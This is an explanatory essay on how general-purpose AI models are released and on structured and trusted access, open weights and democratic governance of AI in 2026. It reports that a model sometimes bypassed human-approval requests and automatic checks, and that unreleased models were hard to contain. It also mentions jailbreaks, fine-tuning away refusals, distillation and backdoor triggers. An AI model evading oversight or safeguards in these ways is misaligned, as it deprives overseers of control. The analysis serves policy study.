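# Transparency, restricted access and democratic participation as conditions for human control over general-purpose AI

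## How general-purpose models are released and what human control over them means

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. The same model can translate a contract, write software, answer a medical question and help to plan an experiment, whereas most earlier AI systems did a single job, such as filtering spam. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States and Moonshot AI in China are among the companies that build large general-purpose models.

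The company that builds a model decides, at least at first, who may use it and for what. Researchers, companies and governments have argued for years about what that decision should be and who should make it. Some hold that people can keep control of general-purpose AI only if developers are open about what they build, public access to the strongest models is restricted, and citizens have a say in who may use them. Others hold that restricting access destroys human control by concentrating it among a few. To judge between these views, readers need to know what a developer hands over when it releases a model and which kind of control each side means.

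### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A trained model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, software repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs fit the training data, and the final numbers contain what the model has learned. The weights are stored in one or more ordinary computer files. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 as a 1.56-terabyte download (TechNews, *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營*, 2026), which is small enough to fit on an external hard drive.

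Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that a model file is both information, which people can inspect, copy and share, and a tool, which does practical work when run on a suitable computer. A developer can release the file, or keep it and let people use the tool remotely for certain purposes.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model's weights, and therefore its behaviour, and costs far less than the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes. Developers also fine-tune models to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone else who has the weights can use fine-tuning to undo that training.

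Refusal training is one of several safeguards (training, filters and monitoring) that developers use to try to stop a model from giving harmful help. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, which are AI systems that check for signs of hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, and attempts to get round the safeguards. If a classifier flags a request, a weaker model answers it and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and admitted that it had tuned the classifiers so cautiously that they sometimes flagged harmless requests. Because the classifiers are separate from the model, anyone with a copy of Fable's weights could run it without these checks.

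Keeping a model's weights secret does not prevent all copying. In distillation, someone sends a strong model many requests, collects the answers and trains another model on them. The new model gains some of the stronger model's abilities, and its owner may release it without comparable safeguards. Anthropic said it had already found large-scale distillation attempts, and Fable's classifiers also check for them.

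### The steps of release

The choice between "open" and "closed" is a false dichotomy, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) puts it. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted release practices from 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access. Release practices in 2026 fit into five levels, from internal use to full publication.

Every model starts out in internal use at its developer, and some are never released. Until a model is released, outsiders can do nothing with it and may not know that it exists. The developer can record everything its staff do with the model, and can retrain it or switch it off. For example, Mills reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A model in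 internal use can still affect the outside world. Mills also traces a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, to unreleased models.

The next step is release to vetted partners, as with Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Approved partners can therefore ask Mythos questions that Fable's safeguards would catch. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), OpenAI gives unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. The developer knows who its users are and can revoke their access, but it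 cannot be sure that nobody else is using their accounts because, as Solaiman notes, people share passwords and screens.

Fable 5.2 is released more widely, as an online service open to anyone. Customers pay $8 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) they send and $40 for every million they get back. They can type into a web page or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), and some developers let them fine-tune a model through the API, within limits. The developer keeps the weights and can log requests, cap their number, tighten a safeguard overnight, close an account or withdraw the model. Anthropic, for example, suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and later restored it. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions government directives as the reason earlier versions disappeared.

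How much a developer sees of the way its online service is used depends partly on bargaining with customers. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days to catch attacks spread over many requests. By September it was withdrawing that rule for enterprise customers, who had complained that they could not use the models with sensitive data, as Willing reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026).

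A developer that releases downloadable weights gives up most of these powers. Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in November 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. People who download an open-weight model can run it on their own machines, fine-tune it and build it into products. The developer does not see what they do and cannot alter or recall their copies. It can attach a licence and try to draw users to a newer version. The main practical barrier is hardware, since a model of this size will not run on a home computer, but a company or university with enough chips can run it and rent it out to people who have none.

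Developers have tried to compromise between releasing a model and withholding it, without much success. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to academics and others whom it approved case by case, but about a week later the weights were on a public file-sharing network (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, *Democratising AI*, 2023). Microsoft researchers who were worried about offensive outputs published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Shevlane argues that this helped nobody, because users either got no text at all or found substitute code online and had the complete chatbot. He concludes that no amount of technical information would allow the good uses of a model while preventing the bad ones.

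Full release adds the training data, the training code and the documentation to the weights. Outsiders can then check what a model learned from, repeat the training and change how it is done. Kimi K3 is not fully released, since Moonshot's announcement, *Kimi K3开放日*, lists the weights, a technical report and some of the infrastructure code, but no training data. Solaiman does count BLOOM, a 2022 model, as fully open. It works in 46 languages, and more than a thousand volunteer researchers built it in the open. Full releases tend to involve smaller models from universities, governments or groups with social aims, according to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), so the models that worry people most are rarely released in the way that tells outsiders most about them.

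A developer can also release a model in stages. In February 2019, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but published only the smallest version, because it feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abusive posts. It released larger versions over the next nine months and published the full model that November, after finding what *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes as minimal evidence of misuse.

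### Three senses of human control

People who argue about release often mean different things by control. Technical control is the ability of those who run an AI system to direct, correct and stop it. Control over use is the ability to decide what people may do with a model and to stop misuse. Public control is the ability of a society to direct and correct the companies and governments that hold powerful AI. If a parliament cannot make a company stop, public control is lacking even when the company's engineers have full technical control of their model.

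One measure can affect control over use, public control and technical control differently. If a company keeps its strongest model in-house, its control over use increases, because outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot reach. Public control decreases, because outside researchers cannot test the model and legislators may never hear of it. Technical control does not change, and it may already be poor. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills about unreleased models that were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Their testimony is anonymous, and some of them thought the problem could be fixed. But an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged on the record that "[k]eeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

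The loss of public control in this example depends on the institutions around the model. Shevlane's own proposal, structured access, lets people use and study a model through a controlled interface without being able to copy or alter it, and he denies that this has to mean secrecy or rule by technology companies. His shorter piece, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, suggests that developers could give researchers special logins with deeper access, and that a neutral third party could take over decisions about permitted uses. Where these measures are not in place, Solaiman's worry about adding to the concentration of power applies, because the organisation that controls access to a model still makes the critical decisions itself.

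### What "democratising AI" can mean

The demand that citizens have a say is often called democratising AI, and Seger and colleagues show that the phrase has at least four meanings.

Democratising use means making AI easier for many people to use, by cutting its price or simplifying its interface. Democratising development means helping more people to build and adapt models, for example by sharing model weights, sharing computing power or offering training courses. Democratising profits means spreading the money that AI earns, for example through taxes or a "windfall clause", under which a company binds itself to donate part of its profits if they exceed a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic output. Democratising governance means spreading influence over decisions such as whether a model should exist, who may use it and what risks are acceptable. Its tools include legislation, public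 hearings, referendums and citizens' assemblies, which select their members by lot so that they resemble the population.

Wider use and shared governance can conflict. If a properly consulted public prefers that only licensed laboratories have a certain model, respecting that decision means restricting use. Seger and colleagues compare this to rules that require a prescription for some medicines. They add that people can benefit from a model without being able to use it. An AI tool for drug discovery can also find new toxins, and few people outside pharmaceutical research need it, so a small group could run it under supervision while everyone has access to the medicines it helps discover.

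When wider access and governance conflict, Seger and colleagues give governance priority, because they think wider access is good only to the extent that the people it affects want it. A supporter of open release might reply that access is a check on power, and that a public which depends on a few companies for its tools is poorly placed to govern them. Emad Mostaque, then the head of the image-model company Stability AI, made a similar argument when he warned against leaving so powerful a technology to "a centralised, unelected entity". Seger and colleagues share the worry, but observe that he was defending his own company's decision to publish its models and left open who should make such a decision. This criticism is fair, because although publishing weights spreads the use of a model very widely, a single company can do it alone and no later vote can reverse it. The argument does not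 settle the factual question of whether real publics would choose limits.

### Conditions, and the claim in dispute

To say that people can keep control "only if" certain conditions hold is to say that those conditions are necessary, meaning that there can be no control without them. A single good example of control without a condition refutes the claim that it is necessary. A condition is sufficient if it guarantees control by itself, so a single failure with it in place shows that it is not sufficient. A merely helpful measure makes control easier or more likely, but people might manage without it or fail in spite of it, so showing that it helps requires comparing many cases. Some measures that look helpful may do harm.

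Shevlane's main argument is that rules about how people may use a model need protection against modification, because a user who can retrain the model can remove its developer's restrictions. If he is right, a developer that wants lasting control over use cannot release the weights in a form that people can freely alter. Withholding the weights is not sufficient, however, because users can "jailbreak" a hosted model by wording their requests to get past its safeguards. Outsiders whom Anthropic invited to attack Fable 5 for rewards found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test, and Anthropic itself thinks that complete prevention is probably impossible. Shevlane's argument also concerns only control over use and leaves open whether withholding weights is good or bad for public control, so a claim that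 some condition is "necessary for control" is unclear unless it specifies the kind of control.

The disputed claim is that human control over general-purpose AI requires openness by developers, limits on access and a say for citizens. If any one of these conditions proves unnecessary, the claim as a whole is false, though the other two might still be necessary. The claim also does not imply that all three together would be enough. "Openness" here means disclosing how a developer trained a model, what tests found and what has gone wrong, which is different from releasing the model's weights. Moonshot releases its weights publicly but has not published its training data, while a company that keeps its weights closed could still tell the public a great deal about its model.

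People take roughly four positions on the claim. Those who would limit access want developers to keep the weights of the most capable models private and offer only supervised use, because nobody can take back a dangerous capability once it has spread. Defenders of wide access and open weights, the subject of an open letter in July 2026, think it is more dangerous for a few companies or governments to hold the technology alone. Advocates of public authority care most about who decides, and want citizens or accountable public bodies, rather than companies, to determine who gets access to what. Those who would control development before release think access rules come too late, since a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. They would limit training and the developer's own use.

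## The case for limiting access to the most capable models

Toby Shevlane worked out the basic case for restricting access in 2022. His main example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that approved customers could use online but could not download. OpenAI permitted uses such as extracting keywords, banned others such as spam, and judged sensitive ones, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It could enforce these rules because it could monitor what customers did and end their access.

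Shevlane calls this arrangement structured access, and it depends on two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use a model and what they can do with it. Developers can build them into the software or into the procedure for getting access. To stop people from diagnosing illnesses with a model, for example, a developer could remove medical texts from the training data, or vet users and turn away anyone who wants to diagnose patients. Modification and reproduction controls keep users from altering the model or building their own version of it.

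Controls on how people use a model fail without controls on modifying and reproducing it. People can get around them by retraining the model or, if they have the training code and data, by repeating the original training without the safety measures. Vetting fails too, because anyone with a copy of the model can give it to people who would have been rejected.

Shevlane compares limiting access to a model to the way laboratories print DNA to order. The laboratories check what customers ask for, send out the strands and keep the machine. As these machines become more widely available, some people want manufacturers to build in locks on what the machines can print, because a customer who owns one can print DNA without a laboratory checking the request.

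### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument for keeping weights private runs like this:

1. The most capable models can help people do grave harm, and harmful requests often look the same as useful ones.
2. Limits on what people do with a model hold only if users cannot alter or copy it.
3. A developer that publishes weights lets everyone alter and copy the model, and cannot take it back.
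4. Nobody can foresee all of a model's effects before people use it, so the power to withdraw or narrow access is valuable.
5. Withholding the weights keeps the capability from would-be attackers for long enough to matter.

If all five hold, developers of the most capable models should keep the weights and offer only supervised use.

Computer security provides the best evidence that harmful and useful requests look alike. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI notes that someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code may want to repair them or to break in. The stakes are also high, since Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026, had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software.

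The evidence from biology is weaker. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The model beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. But Anthropic notes that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the test shows only one of the abilities needed to make a weapon. When Anthropic tested the next version for chemical and biological risks, the model still fell short of the next risk tier in the company's safety policy.

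Limits on the use of current open-weight models need protection against alteration, but better engineering could change that. Shevlane lists several attempts to protect a model that runs on the user's own hardware. Some researchers distil the model into a smaller, simpler network that is harder to fine-tune. Others add weights that make no difference until someone changes them, which makes the model's performance collapse. Others encrypt the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key. In 2022, Shevlane thought that anyone trying to control locally run models faced "an uphill struggle". If one of these methods became reliable, a developer could publish a model's weights and still control its use, which would remove much of the case for withholding them.

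Hosting a model doesn't protect it completely either, because customers can still distil it. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, distillers often work on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts. One method they used to extract Claude's reasoning was to edit earlier parts of a conversation while preserving the record of that reasoning. In September 2026 Anthropic made this impossible for new API accounts. A developer that hosts its model can close such gaps when it finds them, but it has to keep looking.

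Few people dispute that publishing a model is permanent. Expiring software licence keys could in theory let a developer revoke a copy on someone else's computer, but Shevlane considers them less secure than hosting the model, and they don't show the developer how people are using it.

The argument from irreversibility builds on this. A developer that withholds a safe model can still release it later, but one that publishes a dangerous model cannot undo the release. A developer that is unsure whether a model is safe, and expects to learn more, therefore has a reason to withhold it for now, even if it thinks the model is probably safe. Shevlane connects this argument with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they become apparent.

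Claude Fable 5 illustrates the advantage of being able to change a model's safeguards after release. Its classifiers at first caught most biology and chemistry requests. By September, Anthropic had revised the biology safeguards so that they interrupted harmless elementary and medical questions 85% less often. It also began to let the newer Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, but not write programs that exploit them. Anthropic could start with strict rules because it could relax them later, and it could tighten them again if it had relaxed them too much. Moonshot cannot relax or tighten the rules on copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

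But waiting can also cause irreversible harm. A hospital that cannot use the best model to find a flaw in its software may lose its patients' records to someone who finds the flaw another way. Shevlane accepts that withholding a model altogether is also risky, because outside researchers cannot study it and the public loses its benefits. Irreversibility is therefore a reason for caution only where a wrong release would do far more harm than delay. The clearest candidate is an engineered pandemic, where the evidence about what models can do is weakest.

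The last premise, about time, limits how much the argument can prove. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other AI companies would have models in the class of Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and could release them without safeguards against misuse. On that forecast, withholding the weights of Mythos gives defenders a head start of about a year at most, which may be worth having if they use it to repair their software. It does not give anyone lasting control over how the capability is used, because an attacker who cannot get Mythos will eventually get something as good from another developer. A single developer's limits can at best preserve control over the use of its own model, so lasting control over the capability would require every developer that reaches it, in every country, to limit access too.

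### Misuse and loss of technical control

The five premises concern people who set out to do harm. A separate argument for limiting access is that whoever runs an altered copy of a model may lose control of it. Shevlane notes briefly that safety researchers try to make AI systems responsive to human oversight as well as hard to misuse, and that their work loses much of its value if others can undo it. People might do so from malice, from carelessness or because of competitive pressure. A careless or hurried company that means no harm can still end up with a model it cannot direct or stop, and the original developer would have no means to step in.

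One weakness of this argument, which the misuse argument doesn't share, is that it assumes the developer has better technical control over its own copy. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 found that the model could still sometimes bypass requests for human approval and the automatic checks on its actions. Developers have also reportedly struggled to contain some of their own unreleased models. Still, keeping the weights private means that fewer copies exist and that one company can retrain the model or switch it off. Shevlane gives no example of an altered copy that escaped its user's control, so this part of the case is based on what could happen.

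Vetting users does little to prevent misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its makers did not intend. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misalignment as well as from misuse. An identity check can expose an impostor, but an honest security tester can still lose control of a model. OpenAI therefore advises its vetted customers to run their work in a closed environment without access to sensitive systems or the open internet, and to have another system review risky actions before the model carries them out. These precautions protect technical control wherever a model runs, while limits on access mainly protect control over how it is used.

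### How trusted-access programmes work

If AI developers withheld dangerous abilities from everyone, people who defend computers and develop medicines would have to go without them too. Developers have responded with trusted-access programmes, in which they check the user instead of guessing the purpose of each request.

In April 2026 Anthropic initially limited outside access to Claude Mythos Preview to organisations it had chosen for Project Glasswing. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare before such capabilities spread. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits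 for them, and priced the model at $25 per million tokens sent and $125 per million received.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security standards before it could use the model. Anthropic selected them by how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

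OpenAI, which had started a pilot in February, took a different approach from Anthropic. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it said that deciding centrally who may defend themselves was neither practical nor appropriate, and promised objective criteria and automated identity checks. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced three tiers of access with published requirements, and OpenAI now sorts users into tiers in both cybersecurity and biology.

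The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, OpenAI's published rules for its Daybreak cybersecurity programme, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, which covers its restricted biology model.

| Programme and tier | Who may apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, response to attacks, checking suspected flaws |
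| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks and writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on the strongest general models |
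| OpenAI, Rosalind Discovery | Organisations | An older Rosalind model for everyday research, under stricter monitoring |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Research | Organisations | Advanced biological work, with the newest model for a limited set of users |

Access tiers can differ greatly in how many sensitive requests a model will complete. OpenAI built an internal test from advanced hacking requests, such as getting round a login or combining several flaws into one attack. Its specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Daybreak Red users can reach, completed 95% of them. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, or 2% with Daybreak Blue approval. Blue approval removes the outer filters that screen requests, but the model still refuses what it was trained to refuse, and OpenAI had to train a separate model to change that. The test measures how often a model responds, not how much harm its answers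 could do.

Checks become stricter as the risk rises. Individuals applying for Anthropic's Defense Access must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must give their registration details and attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. For Red Team Access, organisations must also carry out background checks and prove their expertise, for instance with a recognised testing accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A small testing firm without such proof can qualify if it has at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration and evidence of recent work. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to sign in with a physical security key, which protects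 against stolen passwords but not dishonest staff.

OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to qualified business customers in the United States in April 2026 and to eligible organisations worldwide in September. Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and confine the model to approved users in a secure setting, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). During the preview, OpenAI's *Request access* form also required a named person responsible for safety and a way for staff to report misconduct. OpenAI decides which tier an organisation qualifies for. The organisation's owner or administrator then accepts the terms, and the organisation switches the model on for particular people. They may use it only for internal work, not in products for customers.

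Some safeguards still apply to approved users. In a separate programme for life scientists, OpenAI lets its models give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocks anything connected with weapons. Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data in all its cyber tiers, and approval for cybersecurity does not loosen its biology safeguards.

Developers also want a record of what vetted users do. Anthropic still retains data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, with some exemptions, but it is introducing a system in which customers store the data themselves. Under this system, automatic monitoring continues, but by default the customer's staff, rather than Anthropic's, investigate anything suspicious. This suits a hospital with confidential files, but it also means that customers partly supervise themselves. OpenAI does not exempt Daybreak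 users from data retention by default, and it warned in April that it might limit its more permissive models wherever it could not see who was using them or why.

Anthropic and OpenAI can both withdraw access quickly. Anthropic may narrow or end it "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If an organisation has more users in Anthropic's developer console than its Red Team or Specialized tier allows, all its workspaces there lose access until the number falls. The contract in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which covers biology work on its general models but not on Rosalind, requires customers to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI may suspend customers without a refund.

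Anthropic has found a way to spread the benefits further without letting more people give Mythos instructions. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it reasons that most of the danger arises when a malicious user can steer the model directly. Business customers can therefore have Mythos scan their code through a product called Claude Security, which gives them a list of flaws and suggested repairs but does not let them ask Mythos for an attack. Claude Security adds to Shevlane's separation of the tool from the information needed to copy it by also separating the tool from its results, so many more organisations can benefit from Mythos than Anthropic would trust to operate it. The method suits narrow, predictable tasks, but would be of little use to, for example, a biologist who does not yet know what to ask.

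### Anthropic's position in July 2026

In late July 2026, Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in response to a dispute over Chinese open-weight models. American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using these models. Many technology companies had signed an open letter defending open weights, but Anthropic had not. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

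He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. He argues that this danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights, and that the worst case may be a model that nobody outside its army and secret police ever sees. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier in these respects, because developers can hardly monitor them or add safeguards, and cannot withdraw them. But banning American businesses from using them would not help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

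Amodei supports three other measures. He wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. He also wants action against industrial-scale distillation. Finally, he wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, covering cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because it too has reason to fear biological weapons.

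He rejects the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and fears that in biology it could help attackers more. A capable model might quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to deliver, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. He presents this as a concern to be settled by testing, and also mentions research that may make open-weight models safer.

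This position is narrower than a general case for closed models because it would let developers publish even a very capable model if testing showed that doing so was safe. In practice, an enforced testing requirement would be harder for open releases to meet. A company that hosts a model with dangerous abilities can put filters around it and check who uses it, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos. If it publishes the weights instead, it has to make the model safe before release in a way that survives retraining, which no developer has yet shown it can do reliably.

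### Objections about profit and power

Opponents of access limits point out that the developers who recommend them sell closed models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who warn of regulatory capture, in which rules presented as safety measures would protect the largest companies from competitors, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. When Anthropic did not sign the letter, Sacks accused it of defending its business model, Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported. Google and OpenAI, Anthropic's two biggest closed-model rivals, signed after first abstaining.

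Measures that serve both safety and profit deserve close scrutiny, though a commercial motive does not make an argument false. Action against distillation, for example, stops people from copying a model's abilities without its safeguards, but it also stops competitors from catching up cheaply. Outsiders cannot tell from the measure itself which purpose matters more to the company. Amodei's opposition to a ban counts somewhat in his favour, since he concedes that a ban would have shielded American AI companies from competition.

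The deeper objection to limiting access is the power it gives AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the trusted-access programmes as a new centre of power in the industry. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also need an AI company's permission. Researchers depend on it as well. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can modify and study them more freely than closed ones.

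Shevlane anticipated the objection and replied that the company hosting a model need not decide who uses it. Governments could set the rules and leave developers to apply them, as they do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. They could also require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access, or independent civil society bodies could set the standards. He also suggested a shared platform that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide consistently who may use which models.

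He also doubts that publishing a model spreads power as its defenders suppose. Like Seger and colleagues, he distinguishes the freedom to use a model from a say over how others use it. He thinks the people who gain most from a freely available technology may be those who already have power. If handcuffs become widely available, the police benefit, because only they may lawfully arrest people. Similarly, an employee cannot use an AI surveillance system to monitor the boss. Structured access might protect people with less power, since a developer could refuse access to a government that wants to use AI for political repression.

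The handcuffs comparison fits surveillance better than computer security. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of open-source software needs no legal authority to find and repair its flaws, and a strong model would make that person more powerful. The point about regulation is more convincing, because it shows that access can be limited without leaving the decision to the developer. The programmes of 2026 do not yet achieve this. The US government takes part in reviewing Anthropic's highest tier, but OpenAI's biology contract lets the company suspend access at its "sole discretion", and Anthropic invites rejected applicants to reapply to the company after seven days.

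## The case for wide access and open weights

Under the trusted-access programmes of 2026, AI companies still decide who may use their strongest models. Defenders of open weights doubt that better admission rules would solve this, because whoever can grant access can also refuse it. They want many people and institutions to hold the technology themselves.

The most persuasive advocates of wide access accept that AI could cause harm. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski acknowledges that more capable systems could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he thinks it matters just as much who controls the technology, and he considers the concentration of that power in a few companies a risk in itself.

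Four arguments support wide access and open weights. Outsiders can test models they can download, nobody can cut off a user who holds a copy, relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and competition limits developers' power. One can accept any of these arguments without the others, and not all of them support the same kind of control.

### The open letter of July 2026

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 made the dispute urgent. Anyone could download the model, which rivalled the best American ones, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. On 24 July Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared an open letter in what Fortune (2026) described as his first post on X. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and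 Hugging Face.

The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They argue that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on strong models without training their own or paying frontier-model prices for every task. They ask the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as an ordinary technique and want targeted legal measures against unlawful copying of closed models.

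The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are published, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse, which is a central premise of the case for limiting access. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength, which a ban would take away.

The list of signatories grew quickly. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reported 235 companies on 2 August, including OpenAI. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270.

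Many of the signatories stand to gain. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, notes that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that its biggest customers among the closed developers are trying to depend on it less. Replit, which builds its product on other companies' models, wants cheaper ones. OpenAI may fear a government that dictates which models a company can offer. Anthropic, which did not sign, had an opposing interest because the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, as The Next Web pointed out. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence only of how many businesses depend on open models.

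The immediate threat to open models seems to have receded. In early August the White House was planning a voluntary review of advanced models that would exempt open ones, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

### Testing by outsiders

A researcher who tests a hosted model depends on its developer. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that the developer may watch the tests and can end them, and that the researcher often cannot tell which version is running or whether customers get the same one. A downloaded copy avoids these problems. It stays the same, so others can repeat the test, and the researcher can examine and alter the model's internal workings as well as read its answers.

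Open weights serve public control because regulators and journalists no longer have to rely on what a company chooses to tell them. They can also serve technical control. If outside researchers find a better way to detect or correct a fault in an open model, developers of closed models can try it on theirs.

The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes the same case by analogy with software, where a large and varied community may spot bugs that one company's staff would miss. The analogy only partly holds, because programmers can read source code to see how a program works but can't read a model's weights that way, since they are billions of numbers produced by training. Tan and colleagues note that most of the powerful open models come without details of their training data or of the feedback that shaped their behaviour. Outsiders can observe what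 such a model does but cannot fully check its developer's safety claims or explain why it behaves as it does.

A developer could train a model to behave normally until a secret trigger appears in its input. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital does not accuse any company of this, but it observes in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that people who hold a model's weights cannot use them to prove that no such backdoor exists. Ordinary tests may never include the trigger, and implanted behaviour can survive further training.

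Faults in open models are also harder to fix, because people who prefer a faulty model can keep using it after its developer has published a better one. Outsiders can download only the models that developers publish, which do not include the strongest American ones.

### Copies that nobody can take back

A company that builds its product on a hosted model can lose access to the model through a price rise, a change of policy or a government order. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 after such an order, the Stimson Center concluded that any country relying on American AI now knew that the US government could withhold it at will. A hospital or ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not face this risk. It can also keep its data on site and decide when to change versions.

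The holder of a model's weights gains control over its own use of the model, and technical control too if its staff are competent to run it. A small country gains some protection from the decisions of foreign companies and governments, which is a form of public control. The permanence of a downloaded model also protects people with bad intentions, because there is no "kill switch" for it, as Hedlin (2026) puts it in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Society therefore loses control over use to the extent that individual users gain it.

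Independence also has practical limits. An organisation that cannot afford the hardware for a large model must rent it, and the owner of the data centre can then cut the organisation off. Licences are another limit. Tan and colleagues note that the licence for Meta's Llama models is explicitly revocable, so a law-abiding company could lose the right to use a file it still has.

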